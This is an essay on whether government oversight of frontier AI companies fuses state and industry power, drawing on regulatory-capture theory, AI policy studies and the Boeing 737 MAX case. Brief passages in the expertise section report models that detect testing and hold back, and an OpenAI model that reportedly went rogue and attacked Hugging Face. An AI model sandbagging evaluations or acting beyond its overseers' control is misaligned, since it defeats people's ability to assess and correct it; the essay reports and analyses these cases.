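# State–Industry Fusion as an Objection to Frontier AI Regulation

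## What the objection claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Building one costs so much that only a handful of companies try. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, and China also has several. People in the field call these companies labs.

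Three public bodies deal with the laboratories most directly. The American one is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then CAISSI in autumn 2026. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department wants it to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The British institute also tests frontier models and has no statutory powers over the companies. The third body, the EU AI Office, is part of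 the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models that breach their duties under the AI Act.

### The case for a check

The argument for regulating frontier AI companies starts from a conflict of interest. A company that decides alone whether its new model is safe enough to release earns revenue if it releases the model and loses money if it delays, while much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on other people. The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* added the technical argument that dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and developers may miss them without intensive testing, so rules that apply only after release may come too late. It proposed safety standards, an authority able to identify and punish breaches, and possibly licences for deploying or even developing frontier models.

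Other industries already work along these lines. The Associated Press gives the example of car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University has made the same point about finance. She wrote that Congress would laugh at the head of JPMorgan if he told lawmakers that banking was too complicated for them and that banks should therefore write their own rules against money laundering.

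The strongest case for regulation is that someone with no stake in a launch should be able to stop it, and only a state has the authority to stop a rich company that wants to proceed. This argument does not require officials to be wiser than engineers.

### The argument in steps

The critics mostly agree that the laboratories have, or soon will have, too much power. They doubt that closer dealings with the state would take any of it away. None of them sets the argument out in full, but the pieces fit together like this:

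1. Overseeing frontier AI takes a continuing relationship between the state and the laboratories.
2. That relationship makes each side dependent on the other.
3. Parties that depend on each other do not oppose each other when it matters.
4. So oversight merges the public and private powers that it was meant to keep apart.

The end point is state–industry fusion: mutual dependence of government and leading companies so strong that neither can afford to oppose the other.

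The first premise is plausible for any oversight that involves examining the models themselves. Laboratories keep releasing new models and hold the best information about them, so a single inspection soon goes out of date. Even a light-handed policy produces regular contact. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that rejected licensing in favor of a voluntary 30-day procedure in which laboratories give the government access to new models before release. Several AI executives reportedly now think officials expect them to take part. The premise is much weaker for liability or disclosure rules, which a court or an agency can enforce from a distance, and some of the critics propose alternatives based on such rules.

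The Cairo Review supports the second premise with a fairly concrete list. The laboratories need government help with chips, electricity, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets. Defence and intelligence agencies want the best models running on their own secure systems. The dependence seems real, but hardly anything on the list comes from safety oversight.

The third premise matters most. Bank supervisors rely on banks for data every year and still close some of them. Dependence becomes fusion only if it stops the parties from opposing each other, and the clearest evidence from 2026 is awkward for the critics because it shows two mutually dependent parties in open conflict. Anthropic's model Claude was already in classified government systems when the company refused to drop two limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. President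 Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged him in two federal courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*.

Later events fit the critics' view better. The White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive to discuss the company's newest technology, and by early June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Then the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of that model, over a safety flaw that Anthropic called limited. So the third premise fails as a general rule. A weaker version survives, and the objection needs at least this version, in which dependent parties quarrel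 and then settle on terms that suit them both, without the public taking part in the negotiation.

### Five critics and their remedies

The word "fusion" entered this dispute from the American right. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser, answered that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", as Fortune (2026) reported. He feared a government AI that shapes what people read and makes benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he warned that the United States might beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, also records that Sacks blamed the heads of the laboratories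 for frightening the public into such ideas. He implies that AI companies should be privately owned and that government should stay out of development. Sacks himself has ties to both government and industry. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists him as co-chair of the president's science council and co-founder of a firm with investments in AI and defence companies.

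Adam Thierer made the longer free-market case three days later, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership), "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, and what he calls "state corporatism". He argues that officials who co-own AI systems must decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead, so political choice replaces competition. He accepts some regulation, and recommends broad-based taxes or "generally applicable regulations", which apply to everyone and require no partnership.

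In December 2024 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in start-ups, described meetings with Biden administration officials to the journalist Bari Weiss on the podcast of her publication, The Free Press. By his account, quoted by the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026), the officials said AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". They also told him not to back AI start-ups, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). The plan he describes fits a theory he already held. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he says that every society is an oligarchy, because small elites can organise and large majorities cannot.

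Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon denied the story on the same podcast: "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports him saying that he had been in a room with the administration and other companies but had never heard a proposal of that kind. Both men have money at stake, Andreessen as an investor in small companies and Altman as head of one of the big ones. The Biden administration's 2023 order made developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters, but unlike the plan Andreessen recalls, it did not limit how many companies could build them. Still, Altman's own preference gives the worry some support. He told Weiss that safety rules should affect only "OpenAI and a small handful of others", which would spare start-ups but leave the regulator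 dealing with just those few companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces a conversation in which Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz go approvingly through Trump's campaign promise to repeal the Biden order, which Trump kept within days of taking office.

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai comes closest to making the whole argument. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) criticizes the white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors, he noted, had connections to OpenAI and Google. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore keep the public away from the full model and allow only a narrow service on top of it. The people inside the companies keep the full version, which gives them a lasting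 advantage in knowledge over everyone else, "including governments seeking to regulate or constrain them". He adds that licensing makes it harder for newcomers to catch up, and that anyone who craves power can then seek it either in the laboratories or in the government departments that decide who may build.

Howard would regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, protect open-source models and build up expertise inside government. His argument depends on how powerful AI becomes, a condition its admirers tend to leave out. He concedes that if AI progress levels off, licensing would lead to some capture of "a fairly valuable product space", which society can live with. He sees grave danger only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. His advice not to hurry also relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general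 AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast was easier to rely on in 2023 than after Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

From the left, the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the industry's power, makes a similar diagnosis but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. It argues that governments' and philanthropists' interest in catastrophic risk helped "further cement government relationships with the tech industry". Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry, and the American and British institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and the data firm Scale AI. In 2024, California came close to imposing binding documentation and review duties through a bill called SB 1047, but much of the industry fought it and the governor vetoed it. AI Now concludes that the earlier enthusiasm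 for regulation was shallow. The industry's opposition also suggests that regulation can act as a check, since companies seldom fight that hard against a rule that serves them. AI Now wants enforceable rules and vigorous use of existing law. Its co-directors, Kak and Myers West, writing with the historian Glickman, add that talk of an arms race with China makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic, and that promoting "national monopolies" does not reliably make a country more competitive.

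All five fear the same outcome but disagree about its cause. Sacks and Thierer criticize state ownership, Andreessen an alleged cartel, and AI Now oversight that is too weak to count as oversight. Only Howard objects to regulating model development itself. Agreement across so much of the political spectrum is a reason to take the worry seriously, but it lends little support to the specific claim that oversight produces fusion.

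### Fusion and its neighbours

Four different complaints tend to run together in this debate. Regulatory capture is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it oversees. California's bill SB 813, as AI Now described it in 2025, would have pushed that way: companies could certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a shield against lawsuits. State domination is the reverse, a government using its leverage to make companies serve those in office. Trump's order against Claude is an example, at least on Anthropic's view of the dispute. Nationalisation is a matter of legal ownership, as in the Sanders bill, under which the public would hold shares, votes and board seats. (The Cairo Review uses "soft nationalization" more loosely, for a system of "private ownership, public dependence". That is much nearer to fusion.)

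In fusion the companies stay private, neither side commands the other, and both lose the will to object. A possible example came in September 2026, when OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the centre that tests such models, interviewed Altman on stage at an international meeting, and that Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process". A month earlier the White House had invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review the finished framework for submitting their models, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*.

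None of this proves that the review was soft. In July Altman had said that OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). The changes may have resulted from government oversight working in private, or they may have been a courtesy between partners. The two look alike from outside, so the charge of fusion is hard to prove and equally hard to dismiss.

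The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Giving a captured regulator a bigger budget and its own engineers might free it from the companies' influence, but would do much less against fusion, where the government as a whole wants the companies to succeed.

The dependence, if it exists, could arise through six channels. Officials may rely on company expertise because they have too little of their own. Model-access agreements let the state see new systems on terms that the laboratories help to set. Staff move between government and the companies. Defence and intelligence contracts make the government a customer, and shareholdings would make it an investor with a direct interest in the companies' profits. The last channel is oversight by bodies that the companies pay for.

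## How a regulator comes to share a company's interests

Each of these channels gives officials a reason to care how a company fares. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how such reasons change a regulator's decisions, mostly in industries very different from AI, such as trucking, banking and nursing homes. The earliest theory was about industries that win over a regulator to increase their profits. Later research looked at officials who come to agree with companies without wanting anything in return, which is closer to what critics of frontier AI regulation fear.

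### Regulation as a purchase

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with Stigler ever since.

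Stigler starts from the power to coerce, the one resource that a state does not share with even its most powerful citizens. An industry can ask the state to use that power in four ways: to pay it subsidies, to keep out new rivals, to hold back substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and to fix prices. Subsidies would attract newcomers to the industry to claim a share of the money, a drawback that keeping out rivals doesn't have. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

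Politicians go along because industries follow these policies more closely than voters do. An oil import quota may cost the country billions, but it costs each voter little, so hardly any voter will take the trouble to study it, while the refiners study it closely. A politician who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to finance a more obliging successor, and most of the voters who benefit from the refusal will never know about it. Industries that get what they want supply votes and resources such as campaign money in return. Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler. Olson had argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

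Stigler's best evidence comes from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks and every state limited how heavy a truck could be. He reasoned that if those limits followed economic interests, they should be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railways specialised in the long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for, and where the roads were good. Data from 48 states fitted all three expectations, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

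A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, was less successful. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the words "as a rule" as the main example. That criticism seems fair, because Stigler gave a good explanation of how industries get the regulation they want but showed only that they sometimes do.

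Frontier AI partly fits Stigler's theory. A handful of laboratories have enormous sums at stake, while the public has only a vague interest in the details of model testing. But Stigler also expected licensing to come late or never where an organised group stands to lose by it. The venture capitalists who back the laboratories' would-be competitors, Andreessen among them, are such a group, so by Stigler's reasoning a licence that shuts out start-ups should be hard to get.

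The theory also treats the state as a seller, with politicians who grant favours for payment and have no use for the industry's product themselves. But a government that wants the best models for its own intelligence agencies loses something directly when it stops a release. Stigler mentions that the state may single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes", which comes close to state domination, but he treats burdensome regulation as an exception and says little more about it.

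### Secrets, and officials who need no reward

In Stigler's model, the regulator simply does what the political bargain requires. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of what happens inside the agency. A central one has three tiers: a legislature, a regulator and a company. The company knows something that the legislature does not, usually its true costs, and the legislature employs the regulator to find out. If the regulator reports what it learns, the legislature sets stricter terms and the company loses the money it was making from the secret. The company will therefore pay the regulator up to that amount to report that it found nothing. The payment can be a bribe or a well-paid job a few years later.

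For an AI lab, the secret would be how dangerous its own tests suggest a model is. The remedy this theory implies is to make the regulator's silence less valuable. A legislature can reward the regulator for reporting bad news, or require companies to publish enough information that the regulator has little left to hide. Both remedies assume an official who would rather do the job properly if the rewards were equal, so they do nothing about one who sincerely sides with the company.

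A regulator can come to share a company's interests without breaking any rule or feeling any conflict. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture in his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the standard modern collection on the subject, edited by Carpenter and Moss. He chiefly had in mind bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. In Kwak's account, officials adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, people in their social circle, and people whose wealth or intellect they admire. He told ProMarket that cultural capture is more an outcome than a strategy. The industry does not need to plan it.

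Cultural capture is hard to measure, but Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tried in a 1992 study of Australian nursing-home inspectors. Nursing homes suited the study because inspectors visit them repeatedly and get to know the managers. Makkai and Braithwaite found that what people call capture was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and lacking toughness. These did not reliably occur together. An inspector might sympathise with a struggling manager and still write a damning report, so friendliness between officials and a company is poor evidence that the officials have become lenient.

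### Why cooperation carries the risk

*Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Braithwaite and the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres, explains why a sensible regulator would want to be friendly. It describes a game in which the company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or punish immediately. If the two meet only once, the company is tempted to cheat a flexible regulator, and the regulator, expecting that, punishes. They end up with evasion and lawsuits, although both would have preferred compliance and flexibility.

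A regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly have reason to cooperate. The regulator stays flexible as long as the company complies, punishes it when it evades, and becomes flexible again once it complies. A company that expects to deal with the same agency for years then does best by complying, so cooperation gets the best compliance. Reiss (2014) argues that companies also usually know things nobody else knows and have more incentive to tell them to a friendly regulator. She thinks that calling any close relationship "capture" condemns it before anyone has looked at the benefits.

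The conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make capture easier. Officials who meet the same executives for years, and have the discretion to forgive a lapse, can trade favours. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the cooperation that others gave up by rotating staff or removing discretion, so they proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group becomes a third player. The group gets all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Even if the company wins over the regulator, the group can still expose the deal or sue.

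The obvious weakness of tripartism is that companies can win over the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the role, so that a group that grew too close to the companies would lose it. A group that refuses every compromise can also do harm, by wrecking the cooperation that made the arrangement worthwhile. Frontier AI adds a problem that did not arise with nursing homes. Much of what a tester learns about a model's abilities in cyberattacks or biology is dangerous to pass on, so the first of the group's three rights, access to information, is the hardest to grant.

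### A threshold for blocking a release

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how dependence would affect a decision.

Suppose that a regulator must decide whether to block the release of a new AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the release causes serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *L* the benefit that society loses if the release is delayed. An independent regulator blocks when the expected harm is greater than the loss:

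*pH* > *L*

A tied regulator also counts *T*, which is what blocking would cost the state itself. That might be a late delivery to an intelligence agency, or the embarrassment of a minister who has praised the company in public. A state that owned shares in the company would have their fall in value to add. The tied regulator blocks only when

*pH* > *L* + *T*

With *H* at $100 billion and *L* at $2 billion, the independent regulator blocks any release with a risk above 2%. If *T* is $4 billion, the tied regulator's threshold is 6%. A model with a 5% risk has an expected harm of $5 billion, well over the $2 billion cost of delay, but the tied regulator approves it, along with every other release with a risk between 2% and 6%. It still blocks releases with a risk above 6%, so it can cite real refusals as proof of its independence.

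The gap between the two thresholds is *T* divided by *H*. If the possible harm is ten times as large, at $1 trillion, the thresholds become 0.2% and 0.6%. A wrong decision can still cause an expected net loss of up to $4 billion, but probably no safety test could distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.6% risk. The larger the possible catastrophe, the harder it is for outsiders to show that the regulator used the wrong threshold.

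*T* can also be negative, when a company is out of favour and officials would enjoy stopping it. At minus $1 billion, the threshold drops to 1%, and the regulator blocks models that an independent one would allow. Below minus $2 billion, it would block even a model that carried no risk, which is the plainest form of state domination. Real cases are less clear. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 would fit a negative *T*, but would equally fit a regulator that thought the flaw more dangerous than Anthropic did.

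The model leaves out several things. Nobody knows *p*, and the company supplies much of the evidence for any estimate. A regulator with no stake in the company that accepts its figure of 1% when the true risk is 5% makes the same mistake as a regulator with a stake. Cultural capture and secrecy work mainly by distorting the regulator's estimate of the risk, so removing *T* would not fix either. Regulators can also ask for changes to an AI system, while the formula allows only approval or refusal. The state is made up of several ministries, an army and the courts, which may have very different stakes in the same company. Officials also fear being blamed for a disaster caused by a system they approved, which can make them stricter than the public would want.

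The most serious omission is a principle for telling *L* from *T*. If delaying a model would leave the country less able to defend itself, that is a loss to the public and belongs in *L*, which an independent regulator would also count. If the delay would only disrupt a contract that a ministry wants to keep, the cost belongs in *T*. Supporters of a release will describe the cost in the first way and critics in the second. Anyone who claims that fusion corrupted a decision therefore has to say what the public's interest in that decision was.

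### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss define regulation as captured when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Carpenter's chapter in their book turns this definition into three tests. Anyone alleging capture must state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry pushed for the move and plausibly caused it. Wallach notes in a review of the book that most people who allege capture never attempt this.

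Even when an agency has been captured, the degree matters. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off without the regulation altogether, and weak when industry influence has reduced its benefits but the rules still do more good than harm. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency rather than repair it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that the older and more extreme diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them". They think corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, is now more common than the kind Stigler described, in which industries wanted rules strong enough to keep rivals out.

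The third test matters most for fusion. If a government is lenient with a laboratory because it wants the laboratory's models for itself, the company may have done nothing to cause that leniency. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition this is not capture, even though the public gets the same lenient decision. Fusion can therefore exist where a study finds no capture, and evidence of heavy lobbying is not enough to establish it. This limits what the research on AI policy can show about fusion, because nearly all of it is about influence by companies.

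### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to find out which kinds of influence matter. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with American and European experts from government, universities and civil society. The interviewees looked at a table of ways companies can influence policy and said which ones mattered in American AI policy at the time.

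| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
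| Media capture | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as important in only four interviews, and nobody thought companies were using private threats. One expert said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else and critics feel they are losing even when they have a point.

Several of the answers do not fit the fusion thesis well. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. None suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak says they do with finance. Most feared weak rules or no rules, which is closer to corrosive capture than to the cartel Andreessen described. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that talk of barriers to entry made no sense when a single training run might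 cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge most of the ranking's limits. It orders channels by how many interviewees mentioned them, not by how much they changed policy. The sample was not random and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews also took place in early 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for such models. They therefore cannot show whether the exchange of staff between government and industry will grow once there are rules to interpret, as some interviewees expected.

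Others argue that AI regulation is especially easy to capture. Metcalf (2025) points to rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few hands. The R Street Institute cites a study that adds public panics about technology, during which lawmakers feel they must act before they understand the subject and industry experts help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the law on fraud and liability for harm, which courts apply case by case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that interests outside the AI industry might also capture a central AI regulator. These arguments give reasons to expect capture but do not show that it has occurred.

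Technical claims about AI safety are a subtler route. Yew and Judge (2025) show that these claims can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). In the threshold model, a company that chooses the test influences what everyone believes about *p*. The company need not be dishonest, since the test may be a good one for the risks it had in mind.

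Two studies from 2026 have counted cases. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kinds were stories such as "regulation stifles innovation" and companies breaking or stretching laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. The count reflects what journalists reported around those events and is weak evidence that companies changed policy. Many of the instances would fail Carpenter's tests, because repeating a slogan is only an attempt to influence policy, and breaking a law does not mean a company has captured the people who wrote it.

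Tran and colleagues tested one suspected route, in which a company uses its technical knowledge to swamp an agency with evidence. A company could do this when an American agency invites written comments from the public, as it usually must before making a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI and extracted every source the comments cited. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

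The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control the information that reaches regulators. They did not measure whether agencies followed the comments, and they note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Still, the comment process is the only place where companies must put their evidence in writing for anyone to check, and they provided rather little. If their superior knowledge gives them power over officials, it probably does so in meetings and testing arrangements that leave no public record.

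## Dependence on company expertise

The power a laboratory gains from knowing more than officials depends on what they need to know and whether they could learn it elsewhere. To judge a frontier model, a regulator has to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold up against someone determined to misuse it, and how the company trained the model and uses it internally, often before release.

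| Subject | Who knows | What an outside tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The company, and anyone with full use of the model and the skill to test it | A great deal, although a low score may only mean a poor test |
| Safeguards | The company knows the design, and attackers discover the holes | Some of the flaws, but never how many remain |
| Internal use | The company, from its own logs | Almost nothing, unless the company tells |
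| Training | The company | Almost nothing, unless the company opens its records |

The lower half of the table is the harder part for a regulator. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might notice an AI system operating beyond human control. They concluded that many of the most telling traces, such as a model's internal usage records, are not public. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models went rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A congressman cited the incident at a hearing the same week, relying on OpenAI's own disclosure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

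### Checking the company's work by the company's method

A government can come to depend on a company's expertise even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory that built the model has already decided to test whether it could help a beginner who needs instructions, for example, but not whether it could save a trained biologist months of work. The laboratory has written test questions to match and decided to hold the model back if it scores 70 or more. It runs the test on its own computers, gets 55 and says the model is safe to release. The ministry repeats the test, gets 56 and agrees, but it has checked only the score, not the laboratory's choice of danger, questions or threshold.

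The ministry's check is useful because the laboratory might have misreported its score. But the ministry has not examined whether the beginner was the right person to worry about, whether the questions measure useful help, or why the limit is 70.

The invented ministry is close to current practice. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) found that under the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments, the companies define the risks, select the criteria and interpret the results. Rost cites a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which found no common threshold for dangerous capabilities. An official who thinks one laboratory's limit is too generous therefore has no agreed standard to appeal to, but can compare it with the other laboratories' limits. The differences are good evidence that each limit is a choice rather than a technical fact.

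Interpreting test results is the hardest step to take away from the company. According to Rost, some models can tell with up to 80% accuracy when they are being tested, and adjust their behaviour. A low score may then mean that the model lacks an ability or that it held back. Rost thinks even full access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training logs would not settle which. The company may not know either, in which case the regulator is relying on the company's best guess.

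Rost generalizes from this that overseers must be able to evaluate a system independently, and that they lose that ability as the system surpasses them. He contrasts AI with nuclear inspection, where an inspector can count centrifuges without being cleverer than the people who built them. The contrast seems overstated, because a tester can confirm that a model broke into a computer without being able to do it personally, just as a chess arbiter can confirm a checkmate by a much stronger player. His argument is stronger for negative results, because no test proves that an ability is absent, and a regulator who approves a release relies on that absence.

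### Budgets, staff and computing power

A state that wanted its own threat models and tests would have to pay for them. CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the amount available this year at about $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will need closer to $100 million.

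By its own account, UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. Transformer estimates that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. In October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

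These sums are small beside what the laboratories spend. One of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned a billion-dollar training run, which is enough money to fund CAISI at its present level for a century. But the comparison makes the state look weaker than it is, because testing a model costs far less than building one, just as a car safety agency needs a smaller budget than a car maker.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, gives two other figures that come up often in this debate: nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. These figures show where the resources are, but they don't measure what a regulator lacks. The private sector includes banks, start-ups and cloud companies as well as the handful of laboratories, and a testing body needs only a few hundred specialists, a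 small part of the profession.

Pay is the more immediate obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told the House that people able to test these models could easily earn more in industry. Britain's institute has still hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut, according to a Bloomberg column published by Mint in September 2026. So a government can hire experts, although some come from the companies they will then examine.

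### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a regulator relying on a company's staff comes from American aviation. Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. The FAA has delegated for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best and the agencies have few staff. In 2005 the FAA set up a broader scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, under part 183 of its regulations. The agency authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees can then determine on the agency's behalf whether an aircraft, engine or component meets the requirements for a certificate.

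The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which made it unstable in some situations, and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people on board.

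*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had, in several cases, kept important safety information from the agency because no rule required them to pass it on. Some of them had raised the same problems inside Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found that senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

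The FAA had known about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. Its investigators had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit "will not advocate" for the company. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties available to it.

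Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A more restrained audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, supported the report's main point. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not give its members enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and oversee the unit.

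The House committee called all this regulatory capture, but that term combines two problems that the threshold model separates. In the rudder cable decision, the FAA seems to have counted Boeing's interests as its own. With MCAS, the FAA misjudged the risk, and it could have made the same mistake even if it had no sympathy for Boeing.

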